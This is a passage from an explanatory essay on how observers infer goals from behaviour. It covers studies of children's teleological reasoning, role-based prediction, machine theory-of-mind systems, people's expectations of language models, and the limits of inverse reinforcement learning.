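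Many psychologists think that children understand desires at two or three and beliefs only later. On Perner's account, however, children should find conflicting goals as hard to understand as false beliefs, because a child who thinks of goals as simply good cannot see the same result as good for one player and bad for another. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner tested this in 2013 with a game in which three children raced to fill a stack with beads. They could take beads from a common supply or from one another. Children who passed the false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed. This fits the prediction, but a general improvement in planning could also help children pass the test and lead them to take beads from other players more often.

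Another experiment is harder to explain if children simply imagine themselves in the other person's place. A mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her son can reach and her daughter cannot. The son takes them to his room. When researchers asked where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds wrongly said they would be in her room. In a later version, the mother mistakes the son for the daughter, and children tended to make the same error about where the mother thinks the sweets are. If they had imagined being the mother, they should have realised her daughter couldn't reach the shelf. However, the later version comes from a conference poster.

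Proft, Schuenemann and Rakoczy (2019) take a position in between. They suggest that infants start with a general idea of being in favour of something, without distinguishing between desires, values, goals and intentions. A child with this idea would make most of the same predictions as one who thinks only about objective reasons, so we can't tell from her predictions alone which way she thinks.

### Helping someone who opens the wrong box

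Toddlers will pick up something an adult has dropped and hand it back. Roessler and Perner (2015) explain this by the reasons the situation gives toddlers to act. A 2009 experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues seemed to show that toddlers also take an adult's false beliefs into account when they help.

In an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues, an adult played with a toy caterpillar and put it in one of two boxes. A second adult moved it to the other box and locked both. The first adult then tried to open the empty box. If she had been out of the room during the move, most children went to the box with the toy. If she had watched the move, most helped her with the empty box. The researchers concluded that the children had used her belief to work out what she wanted. Someone who thinks the toy is in a box probably opens it to get the toy, while someone who knows it isn't there must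 want something else.

Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, noticed that the two conditions differed in more than the adult's belief about where the toy was. When she missed the move, she had interrupted her game to fetch her keys, and the other adult moved the toy sneakily. When she saw the move, she stood by and let the other adult handle the toy, as if it weren't hers or she had lost interest. Children might have used these differences to judge whether she would want the toy back.

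To separate the two explanations, the researchers added a third box that had never held the toy. In the key condition, the woman did not see the toy being moved and then tried to open the third box. She couldn't have expected to find the toy there. Children who inferred her goal from her belief should therefore have helped her open it, while children who inferred it from her earlier interest in the toy should have gone to the box with the toy.

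| What the woman did | Children who chose the box with the toy | Children who chose the box she was trying to open |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: missed the move, tried the toy's old box | 28 | 9 |
| 2009: saw the move, tried the toy's old box | 7 | 30 |
| 2018, two boxes: missed the move, tried the old box | 13 | 1 |
| 2018, two boxes: saw the move, tried the old box | 8 | 6 |
| 2018, three boxes: missed the move, tried the third box | 18 | 6 |

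In the 2018 figures, a few children count as choosing the toy's box because they first opened the other box to show the woman that it was empty and then fetched the toy.

The result for the third box strongly favours Priewasser and colleagues' prediction, with a Bayes factor of about 18 relative to the assumption that children had no preference. The factor for the belief-based prediction is 0.00076, which is strong evidence against it. However, in the two-box study, the difference between missing and seeing the move was not significant on a two-tailed test (p = 0.077). In the three-box study, children chose the middle box, the one closest to the woman they were helping, 53% of the time. Excluding those choices lowers the Bayes factor for Priewasser and colleagues' prediction to about 9.

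Jacob (2017), in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, doubts that the new explanation avoids appealing to beliefs. He asks how a child could understand that one adult is playing a trick on another, or see that the woman has gone to the "wrong" box, without attributing a false belief to her. His objection is more convincing for the trick than for the box, because a child who knows where the toy is and that the woman wants it can see that she is at the wrong box, whatever she believes.

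Jacob also points out that the toy's real location gives the child a reason to fetch it, but doesn't explain why the woman is pulling at an empty box. If children understood people only through objective reasons, her behaviour should baffle them.

Jacob's best argument concerns the third box. Children who understand beliefs can also notice that the woman is eager to have her toy. They know she is wrong about where it is and see no reason for her to open a box she has never used, so they may decide that the most helpful thing is to bring her the toy. The belief-based view then predicts the same choice as its rival. If he is right, the experiment shows that children can tell what she wants without relying on what she believes about the box she is opening, but it doesn't show that they ignore her beliefs altogether.

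Both sides agree that the children know the woman's goal. They disagree about whether the children also represent her mind, so the experiment cannot show that people can help others without attributing goals to them.

### Memory, imagination and efficiency

Because any action fits many goals and any goal can be reached through many actions, an observer needs an assumption to choose among them. Csibra and Gergely (2007) compare three methods that each rely on a different assumption.

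| Method | What the observer assumes | Where it works best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember what the action led to before | The same action will have the same result | Quick guesses about routine actions | New actions, or familiar ones that are no longer possible |
| Simulate the other person by asking "what would I do?" | The other person has similar abilities and preferences | Following and anticipating the actions of someone similar | Agents unlike the observer, and actions she has never done |
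| Reason from the efficiency principle | The agent takes an efficient route to its goal | New actions, new goals and non-human agents | When she needs a fast answer or doesn't know the obstacles |

Suppose a man is making coffee and there is no running water. An observer who remembers only that people fill coffee machines from the tap will expect him to go to the tap. If she simulates him or looks for the most efficient alternative, she can predict that he will use a bottle of mineral water.

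It is much harder to tell whether she used simulation or efficiency. Most people would take the easiest option themselves, so both methods usually give the same answer. Infants who understand the goals of boxes and circles seem to rely on more than simulation, because their own bodies are nothing like these agents. But an observer's own experience can matter too, since three-month-olds understood an adult's reaching only after practising with sticky mittens. Csibra and Gergely accept both kinds of evidence and think the methods work together.

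Memory and simulation may not be enough to tell what someone is trying to do. For example, a woman repeatedly pours coffee from one cup into another, washing the empty cup in cold water each time. An observer who has never seen this has no earlier result to remember. If he has never thought of doing it himself, asking what would make him do it may not help either. But when he notices that the coffee has cooled and thinks about what cold cups do to hot liquid, he can work out that she wanted to cool it quickly without diluting it.

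An observer also can't tell from memory alone which of an action's usual results is its goal. Running makes people sweat and sometimes gets them to the bus in time. A passer-by who sees a man running towards a bus stop needs more than these associations to decide that he isn't trying to sweat.

Memory has the advantage of being fast. Csibra and Gergely suggest that a remembered result can supply a first guess, which simulation or efficiency reasoning then checks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm similarly guesses a word and tests it. Guessing from memory and then checking might also explain why nine-month-olds looked ahead along an agent's old path but looked longer when its route was inefficient.

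### What a cashier will do

A customer puts a packet of gum and some money on a shop counter. She expects the cashier to take the money and leave the gum, although she knows nothing about him. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that people make such predictions with a second intuitive theory, separate from the one they use for minds. An observer using this theory identifies people's roles and the rules attached to them, and predicts that people will do what the rules require. The prediction about the cashier holds whether he loves his job or is planning to quit.

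Roles also determine what people can do. Noyes, Keil and Dunham point out in *Institutional Actors* that nobody could officiate at a wedding or score a goal without the institution of marriage or the rules of football. An observer who knows the roles can rule out many actions before considering anyone's wishes.

Aaron Baker (not the Baker of the maze experiments), Dunham and Jara-Ettinger tested how quickly people use roles to predict others in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior* (2024). They had 300 adults read three short stories, pressing the space bar to reveal a few words at a time. One story is set in a shop. In one version the cashier takes the money, in another he takes the gum, and in a third the reader's friend takes the money. Each version ends with the person who took something saying "Thank you".

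People read this ending about 390 milliseconds faster when the cashier took the money than when he took the gum, and about 450 milliseconds faster than when the friend took the money. These estimates average over all three stories. Roles also distorted people's memories. When someone outside the role had done the role's usual job, 70% correctly remembered who had acted, compared with 91% when the person in the role had done it.

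A second study with another 300 adults found similar effects for knowledge. In one story, either the housekeeper or another guest tells the reader in a hotel lobby that the alarm clock in the reader's room is broken. People read the last words of such stories about 160 milliseconds more slowly when the speaker was someone less likely to know, such as the other guest. Both studies gave clear results, but one of the second study's two main comparisons was no longer significant under the exclusion rule the researchers had registered in advance.

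Reading times, like infants' looking times, can't show whether someone predicted an action or only judged it afterwards. A reader may slow down because she expected the cashier to take the money, or because she noticed only afterwards that taking the gum was odd. The studies also can't show that readers use roles instead of goals. The researchers say that roles often come with predictable beliefs, desires and goals, so a reader may think "he is a cashier, so he wants to be paid" before predicting what he will do.

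People do sometimes have to separate the role from the person. A volunteer on a building site may hammer nails because she enjoys it or because it is her job. In *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles*, Aaron Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) model this by adding a bonus to every task the role requires:

Total reward = how much she likes the task + how much she cares about the job (for job tasks only)

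If the volunteer spends half her time painting walls and half looking at her phone, the two must be about equally rewarding overall. Painting gets the job bonus and the phone doesn't, so she must like looking at her phone more than painting when the bonus is left out.

The researchers showed 50 adults a character who made four choices between paid and unpaid tasks, and asked them how much the character liked each task and cared about the job. They repeated this with 21 sets of choices. Their inverse planning model correlated with people's average ratings at 0.87. A count of how often the character had chosen each task correlated at 0.92, but the difference was not significant.

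Counting did not explain all the ratings, because it gave the same score to many cases that people rated differently. The researchers sorted the ratings into six groups, each containing cases that the simpler models could not tell apart, and inverse planning explained some of the remaining differences in five of them. Their conclusion that people mix the strategies is plausible, but the participants rated motives and didn't predict behaviour. A count might often be enough to predict what the character would choose next.

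### Character and stereotypes

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) that people often predict one another from traits, stereotypes and situations without first attributing beliefs and desires. For example, someone who thinks Sam is stingy only has to know what stingy people do in pubs to expect that he won't buy a round of drinks.

Evan Westra, another philosopher, argues that traits are part of how we understand minds. In his view, an observer gets a general idea of a person from a trait and uses it to form expectations about the person's more specific beliefs and goals. The brother would infer from "stingy" that Sam probably wants to keep his money, and would base his prediction about drinks on that.

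The two accounts give the same prediction in the pub but can give different ones elsewhere. Suppose a shop offers a year's supply of coffee for £100, half the usual price. The brother will expect Sam to walk past if he only associates stinginess with spending little, but may expect him to buy it if he thinks Sam wants to save money. With a stereotype, the brother uses his beliefs about a group to predict what someone he hasn't met will do. He needs no information about that person, but his prediction can be no better than those beliefs.

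### What usually comes next

An observer can also learn which actions tend to follow which. The psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir asked people to rate how likely one action was to lead to another. The ratings tracked how often the actions followed each other in large datasets of action sequences, so people have useful knowledge of these sequences. But they could have got it by remembering sequences or by thinking about why someone would do one thing after another.

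In a familiar setting, both methods can give the same answer. The host in the kitchen averaged over his friend's possible goals of tea, a snack and washing up, and was about 91% sure that his friend would turn on the tap after heading for the kettle. If he had instead watched many guests who had these goals as often as he assumed, about 91% of those who headed for the kettle would have turned on the tap. He could have made the same prediction from that count, without any idea of what a goal was.

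The methods give different predictions if the water is off. If the host relied on his count, he would still expect his friend to go to the tap. But if he thinks she wants tea, he can predict that she will look for bottled water, and if he thinks she wants to wash up, that she will leave the dishes for later.

Counting also becomes impractical when earlier actions matter. With 50 common actions, there are 2,500 possible pairs and 125,000 possible sequences of three. An observer would never see most of these often enough to learn what came next. A goal summarises a long sequence in a few words, so he can use something his friend did ten minutes ago to predict what the friend will do next, even if he has never seen the whole sequence before.

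Schachner and Carey found some direct evidence that people use more than habit to predict behaviour. Viewers who thought the character Tim was sorting balls mostly expected him to sort the next one correctly, even though this broke his left-right pattern, while those who thought the movement itself was his goal mostly expected the pattern to continue. People can evidently base predictions on either the task or the pattern of movement, depending on what they think explains the behaviour.

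### Learning to predict without being told the goals

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an early artificial system that learned to predict agents from their behaviour alone. They trained this neural network on simulated agents moving through 11-by-11 grids. Each grid contained four objects, and each agent valued them differently. After seeing an agent once in one grid, ToMnet predicted the agent's next step in a new grid and which object the agent would end up taking there.

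ToMnet didn't have to compute a reward function for each agent first, as inverse reinforcement learning would. But when the researchers limited its summary of each agent to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up with similar summaries. The network had learned something very like the agents' goals because this helped it predict the agents. A predictor may therefore come to represent goals even if nobody designed it to.

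ToMnet relied heavily on the kinds of agents it had been trained on. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random but favoured some directions, it predicted new agents better when they came from the same population as its training examples. Every goal-seeking agent had a fixed reward for each object, so ToMnet's success with them is not evidence that it can predict agents whose goals are unsettled.

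Later work has tested whether such systems can deal with new situations. In 2021, Tianmin Shu and colleagues turned experiments like those on infants into a set of animated tests called AGENT. A network based on ToMnet did well on scenes similar to its training examples but had more trouble with new kinds of scenes than a system that used inverse planning. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments. The resulting system, Centaur, predicts many choices well without being given a reward function for each person, but this doesn't show whether it has learned on its own to represent goals.

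### When the usual thing is no longer possible

In familiar situations, these methods often explain a successful prediction better than an appeal to open-ended purposes does. A commuter who sees her neighbour catch the 8:15 every weekday can predict that he will catch it again. She may not know where he works, let alone what he hopes to achieve there. His habit is enough to explain her prediction, so there is little reason to assume that she also has an open-ended idea of his purpose.

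If the 8:15 is cancelled, the count no longer helps. She needs to know at least roughly what he uses the train for. If he is going to work, he will probably look for a bus, but if he rides only because he likes trains, he may wait for the next one. Habit also can't explain why infants looked longer at the circle's familiar jump once the barrier was gone.

People can use roles to predict behaviour in some situations that the usual rules don't cover, because they know what many of those rules are for. If a power cut shuts down the tills, a customer can reason from the purpose of the usual procedure, which is to get the shop paid, and guess that the cashier will add up the prices by hand or ask her to come back later.

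Predicting people by objective reasons works in new situations, as the child at the rainy party shows, but only if the observer agrees with the agent about what is worth doing. It would have been little help to Gareth Wild's neighbour, who would probably have seen no good reason to park in every space at a supermarket.

Suppose Nina moves to Lisbon, where she knows nobody and has no car, and her brother wants to guess how she will spend her first Friday evening. She has not yet spent a Friday there that he could go by, and no role requires her to be anywhere. If he asks what he would have good reason to do himself, he may wrongly guess that she will go to the cinema. He would do better to start from what she considered a good evening at home, then work out what she could do in Lisbon that she would also consider a good evening.

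## Where people see purpose too readily

Nina's brother can reason about her first Friday in Lisbon because she wants something from it. But people also see purposes that aren't there. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw triangles fight, and preschoolers say that mountain peaks are for climbing and lions are for walking. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen uses the term "promiscuous teleology" for the preschoolers' tendency to explain all kinds of things, including natural objects, by purposes they don't have.

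If people see purposes this easily, they may also see too many in one another. That depends partly on whether they use the same ability to explain a rock as to predict what a friend will do.

### Why rocks are pointy

Most educated adults accept that clocks and eyes are for something, but not that rivers are. The psychologist Frank Keil argued that children make this distinction early. In his 1992 experiment, second graders preferred to explain a plant's green colour by a purpose and an emerald's by a physical cause. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, objected to Keil's describing the purposes with phrases like "it helps there be more of them". People usually talk about helping living things, so the phrase may have sounded odd for an emerald even to a child who thought emeralds had a purpose.

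Kelemen used the more neutral "so that". She showed 48 schoolchildren and 16 university students pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects found where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. She asked why each thing was the way it was and offered two answers, one physical and one that gave a purpose. For the rock, the physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up on top of one another for a long time. For the purpose, half the participants heard that the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them, and half heard that it was so that animals could scratch themselves. Participants could also suggest their own answers.

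The table shows how often each group chose the purpose for the four natural objects.

| Group (16 in each) | Purpose that benefits the object | Purpose that benefits others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade, about 7 years old | 78% | 63% | 71% |
| Second grade, about 8 | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Fourth grade, about 10 | 44% | 69% | 57% |
| University students | 13% | 9% | 11% |

Only five of the 16 students ever chose a purpose for these objects. Among the children, 13 first graders, 15 second graders and 12 fourth graders did so at least twice.

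The fourth graders' 57% is close to chance, so it is weak evidence that ten-year-olds prefer purposes. The younger children's preference is clearer, but they were choosing between two answers, and "bits of stuff piled up" explains little to a seven-year-old who knows no geology. A child may pick the purpose because it is the only answer that gives her a reason for the points.

Kelemen also worried that the children had treated the task as make-believe. In a second study with new participants, she first explained in physical terms how clouds form and asked everyone to think like a scientist. The results were similar, and only the fourth graders showed any shift away from purpose-based explanations.

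### Scientists in a hurry and patients with dementia

People may not fully outgrow the childhood habit of seeing purpose in nature, even when they learn what causes rocks and rain. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012) asked physical scientists to judge explanations of natural phenomena. The scientists accepted more unwarranted purposes when they had to answer quickly. The Psychologist, a magazine, reports that humanities academics did the same in a follow-up. They accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than college students, and no more than the physical scientists. The researchers concluded that scientific training reduces the habit no more than a long education in the humanities does.

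*Means to an end* (2025) reports a later experiment on the effect of haste, with students rather than scientists. Psychologists at Northeastern University asked 157 undergraduates whether nine statements of this kind, adapted from the research on scientists, were true. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 statements on average, while those who had to wait ten seconds before answering accepted 4.52. Random answers would average 4.5, so the rushed students weren't just guessing. But they may have been more inclined to say "true" to anything, and the students who had to wait still accepted about half of the statements.

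Alzheimer's disease can destroy the knowledge that haste makes harder to use. In *Inferring design*, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) studied whether patients go back to preferring explanations that give a purpose. An earlier conference report on part of this work, Lombrozo and Zaitchik's *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (2006), compared 17 patients with 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. Each person answered ten questions by choosing between a purpose and a mechanism. Four questions were about things like cars and eyes, for which adults normally accept purposes, and six were about things like trees and mountains.

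The patients chose purpose-based explanations more often than the other groups did (p < 0.01), and the difference was greatest for the six questions where such explanations were inappropriate. They still favoured purposes for cars and eyes well above chance, so they weren't choosing at random. For trees and mountains, Lombrozo and Zaitchik leave open whether the patients preferred purposes or were undecided between the two answers.

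The usual interpretation is that adults never lose the preference for purposes and only learn to overrule it. A more modest one is that people who have forgotten the mechanism find a purpose easier to understand. One question was why the sun is so bright. The answer "so that animals and plants have enough light to survive" requires only everyday knowledge. The alternative mentioned chemical reactions on the sun, which means little to someone who has forgotten the science. It is also wrong, since the sun shines because of nuclear fusion. Both interpretations predict that patients will choose more purposes. Researchers could test between them by offering a mechanism as familiar as the purpose, such as "the path is muddy because it rained".

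### Design, or a relation between things?

In all these experiments, "so that" answers count as mistakes about why something exists. *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013) suggests that they may not be mistakes, and raises two puzzles for Kelemen's theory. First, infants readily tell natural things from artefacts, so it is odd that schoolchildren would confuse them. Second, if people need a Western scientific education to stop seeing purposes everywhere, it is hard to explain why indigenous people without one can be experts on their local ecology.

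The paper proposes a "relational-deictic" interpretation instead. The meaning of a deictic word, such as "here", depends on who is speaking and where. On this view, a child who says that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves is describing how the rock matters to an itchy animal. She doesn't have to think that anyone shaped the rock for that purpose, and what she means may be true.

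The evidence doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Kelemen's fourth graders preferred purposes that benefited others, which fits the relational view. But her first graders leaned towards the explanation that a rock's points protect it, as if the rock had interests of its own. In an earlier study, she asked preschoolers whether a tiger is "made for something", such as walking and being seen at a zoo, or these are "just things it can do". They said that things of all kinds were made for something. This favours the design interpretation, unless four-year-olds use "made for" more loosely than adults do.

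The results from the Alzheimer's patients suggest otherwise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist* reports that researchers also asked them whether God or a process such as evolution had caused the order in nature. Although the patients saw more purposes than healthy adults did, they were no more likely to say that there was a supernatural designer. So adults can apparently prefer purposes without believing that anyone intended them.

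A better test would use cases where the design and relation accounts predict different answers. A fire extinguisher is for putting out fires even if nobody ever uses it, because its maker intended it for that, whereas a relation needs both of the things it connects. Researchers could therefore tell children about a pointy rock on an island where no animal has ever lived. Children who think the rock was designed should still say it is pointy for scratching, while children who were describing a relation should no longer say so. Researchers could also ask what the points are for from the perspective of an animal, a plant and a climber. If the answers change freely, the children probably don't have a designer's single purpose in mind.

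Rottman (2017) argues that if the bias is part of human nature, it should also appear in China, whose philosophical and religious traditions are very different from the West's. Finding it there would make it harder to attribute the bias to Western religion, but would not show whether Chinese adults who say that the sun shines so that plants can grow mean design or relation.

### Explaining a rock and predicting a friend

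Someone who explains a pointy rock by its purpose usually predicts nothing about the rock, which will stay where it is whether or not animals come to sit on it. The infants who watched the jumping circle, by contrast, seem to have used its goal to predict what it would do once the barrier was gone. None of the experiments on rocks, rain and mountains tested for predictions of this kind. Researchers could test for them by asking whether rocks are blunter where there are no animals, or whether a rock would grow new points if more animals arrived. A child who says no to both does not use the purpose she gave the rock to predict anything about it.

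Kelemen nevertheless thinks the two abilities are connected, and that children explain rocks with an ability they first developed for understanding people. Infants understand very early that agents have goals, and around their first birthday they begin to notice that agents use objects to achieve those goals. Cups, for example, have handles so that people can drink from them. When children don't know why a river contains water, they may extend the same idea and conclude that the water is there for swimming.

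Some evidence links social understanding to seeing purpose in events. In Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events*, researchers compared atheists with people who have Asperger's syndrome, which makes social understanding harder. When explaining events in their lives, the atheists often said things like "there is no reason why; things just happen", and people with Asperger's did so less. The researchers inferred that the atheists had thought of a purpose and rejected it, while the people with Asperger's had never thought of one. However, a person may also fail to deny a purpose because nobody has suggested one.

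Other evidence suggests that the two can vary separately. Zaitchik and Solomon found that Alzheimer's patients did almost perfectly on a task about beliefs, while only about half succeeded on a task about whether an animal stays the same species when its appearance changes. The disease therefore seems to damage people's knowledge of nature before it damages their understanding of beliefs. This doesn't rule out a single ability to find purposes, because the patients may still have that ability but have lost the knowledge that used to stop them from applying it to mountains.

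### Does seeing purposes in nature affect how people judge one another?

If people assume that things generally happen for a purpose, they might also assume that someone who causes harm meant to. *Means to an end* tested this idea in two experiments with a total of 291 people. In one story, two friends visit a chemical plant, and one puts white powder in the other's coffee. In the accidental version, she thinks the powder is sugar, but it is poison and her friend dies. In the attempted murder version, she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and her friend is fine. Someone who infers intentions from outcomes would condemn her in the first version and excuse her in the second.

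In the first experiment, with the 157 undergraduates, the researchers tried to get half of them to think teleologically. These students read a text about teleological explanation and then explained, for example, why candles have wicks. They accepted fewer of the nine false purposes than students who had read an unrelated text, 4.66 on average compared with 5.55. The researchers suspect that the students became wary of teleology because the text also described inappropriate uses of it.

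The same students were also less likely to judge by results, but only when they had to wait before answering. This isn't good evidence for the hypothesis, because both groups were equally good at saying whether the woman had meant to cause harm. Those who condemned the accident may have thought she was careless, without believing she had planned it.

The second experiment replaced the text with a subtler method, in which some of the 134 adults judged the false purposes before the stories and others afterwards. The order made no difference to their moral judgements. Of the four correlations between accepting false purposes and judging by results, one was significant, with people who accepted more purposes finding accidental harm less acceptable (r = −0.25). This correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's judgements, and it is weaker evidence because the other three were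 not significant.

The first experiment also tested how well the students understood other people's beliefs, and their scores were unrelated to how many false purposes they accepted. A student can apparently be good at working out what a friend thinks and still agree that rain falls so that plants can grow. The experiments give little reason to think that people who see too many purposes in nature are much worse at judging whether someone acted on purpose.

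### Three fallacies of teleology

Reasoning from purposes helps people predict what a friend will do, but it misleads them when they apply it to something that has no purposes, such as a river. People misapply it in this way because of three mistakes, and a person can make one without the others.

The first mistake is backward causation, which treats a future event as the cause of a present one. The friend on the couch walks to the kitchen because of her present desire for tea and her present belief about where the kettle is, not because of the tea she will drink in five minutes. If the kettle is broken and she doesn't know it, she will walk to the kitchen even though there will be no tea. Similarly, human taste evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, so people crave them even where vitamins and fibre would do them more good. Someone who predicted people's tastes from the goal of good nutrition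 would expect them to crave vegetables.

A desire for tea is about the future, but it exists now, even if the tea never comes. Explaining an action by that desire therefore doesn't rely on a future event. Not everyone who explains things by their ends makes the mistake of relying on actual future events, either. For Aristotle, a shovel is for digging even if it never digs.

The second fallacy is anthropomorphism, treating something that can't plan as if it could. A person can do this without imagining that the thing has feelings. Suppose a hiker thinks of a stream as trying to reach the sea. He predicts its course by using his own ability to plan a route from the hillside to the coast, so he expects the water to go around a hollow that would trap it. But the water fills the hollow and stays there, because at each point it flows to the nearest lower ground. Yudkowsky's visitor could rely on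 her friend to find another road to the airport because he, unlike the stream, can look ahead.

The third fallacy is to treat a purpose as a property of the object, like its weight. The same stone can be a paperweight to an office worker and a doorstop to her landlord, and nobody could tell which it is by examining the stone. This mistake also leads people to replace one purpose with another. Parental love may have spread because loving parents had more surviving children. Someone who concludes that a mother pulls her child off the railway tracks to spread her genes has confused why her love evolved with why she acts. An observer needs her own reason to predict what she will do next, and that reason explains why she would do the same for an adopted child.

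The two interpretations of Kelemen's results also differ on whether children commit these fallacies. A child who thinks the rock grew points to protect itself is treating it as an agent. If she thinks the rock is for scratching, regardless of who looks at it, she is treating the purpose as part of the rock. But if she means only that the points are useful to an itchy animal, she is attributing the purpose to the animal and making none of the three mistakes.

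### What one answer reveals about a language model

Language models produce fluent answers on thousands of subjects, so people can easily judge them as they would a knowledgeable person. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people infer from one answer what else a model can do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then could change their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

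For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, didn't affect what they expected of it in arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, particularly if the question was easy. A small language model trained on these judgements could predict fairly well which answers would change people's estimates, so their reasoning was far from random.

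People's expectations were also sometimes wrong, because a model's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic sum. It also correctly said where Claire ended up after a series of position swaps in a football team, but got Alice's position wrong in a nearly identical question. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

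A more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and gives it only arithmetic problems. All its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user reasonably assumes that anyone who can do advanced calculus can do elementary calculus, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so a third of its answers are wrong.

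To see how much this matters, Vafa and colleagues scored people's confidence, *b*, against what eight models could actually do:

- if the model answers correctly, the score is *b*
- if it answers wrongly, the score is α × (1 − *b*)

The number α (alpha) sets how much more it matters to avoid a wrong answer than to get a right one. When α is 1, a user should rely on the model if she is at least 50% confident. When α is 99, she should be at least 99% confident.

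On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best when both kinds of error mattered equally, with 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. When avoiding wrong answers mattered 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The table shows this reversal, but it is very small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. It implies that they were about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's. Their high confidence in both is more striking than the difference. These confidence levels are estimates from the small trained model, since the participants never knew which system they were judging and saw only one answer at a time. All eight systems date from 2023 or earlier, so their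 particular mistakes are a poor guide to those of current systems. Vafa and colleagues expect people's judgements to change as they learn more about what language models can do.

The participants were judging ability rather than purpose, but predicting behavior from purpose requires assumptions about both, as it did on the drive to the airport. A user who treats a chatbot as trying to answer her question can expect a reply about trains if she asks about trains, and probably a new attempt if she says the first reply didn't help. These predictions require only a coarse goal, and they don't depend much on whether the system has a stable one. But if she also expects the chatbot to have checked the timetable, she is relying on what she knows about helpful clerks.

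Attributing a purpose to a mistake can also mislead her. If a colleague correctly worked out where Claire was playing and then got Alice wrong, she might think he was careless or joking, because anyone who can do the first can do the second. With a language model, the same reasoning would lead her to see a motive where there was only a gap in its abilities. Just as a host learns to ignore his friend's usual detour along the window, a chatbot's user would need to learn which questions it usually gets wrong before treating a wrong answer as a sign of what it wants.

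## How far behaviour reveals a system's goals

A system's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it chooses its actions, and an observer sees only the combined result. This makes it hard to infer the goal from the behaviour. For example, a user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot learns little about what the chatbot is trying to do, because she doesn't know how good it is at choosing answers that achieve its aims.

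### Computing a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, and a system learns to behave in ways that earn a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and computes a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms for doing this in 2000. A reward function can be more useful than a record of the behaviour. A robot that copied the steps of a person making tea would go to the wrong places in a different kitchen, while one with a reward function for making tea could look for the kettle.

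A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. If the friend values every outcome equally, going to the kettle is as good as spinning round in the hall. Other ambiguities matter less. Doubling all her rewards leaves her ranking of tea and biscuits unchanged. If the tea and the biscuits are in the same cupboard, her host can't tell which she is after, but he can move the biscuits and watch again. He can't rule out the zero reward this way, because it fits whatever she does.

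Engineers therefore assume something about how the agent chooses. Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes a reward of zero because it leaves no margin. Many later methods use the rule from the kitchen example, which allows for random mistakes. Under this rule, someone who valued everything equally would choose at random, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the kettle over the fridge ten times in a row. But the rule doesn't account for consistent mistakes, so if the friend looks for the tea in the wrong cupboard every evening, an engineer who relies on the rule will conclude that she likes that cupboard.

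### Three explanations of the same cup of tea

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an agent's behaviour reveals if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. A planner and reward function fit the agent if the planner, applied to that reward function, produces exactly what the agent does.

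Suppose the friend always makes tea when she could have a biscuit instead. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | Value of tea | Value of a biscuit | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | She takes the best option |
| To avoid tea | −1 | 0 | She takes the worst option |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | She follows a fixed routine |

Watching a friend for longer doesn't reveal whether she wants tea. Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If the kettle breaks, a rational friend who wants tea will boil water in a pan. So will a perfectly irrational friend who hates tea, because that is the worst thing she could do by her own standards. A friend who is only following a routine will do the same if the routine includes using the pan when the kettle breaks. Asking her doesn't settle the matter either, since her answer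 is one more piece of behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as someone might prefer plus to quus, does not rule out the fixed routine. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything the friend would do is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits her contains a planner and a reward function, and a computer needs only a few more instructions to generate her behaviour from them. This means no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed routine is that million-bit program plus a note that she wants nothing, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

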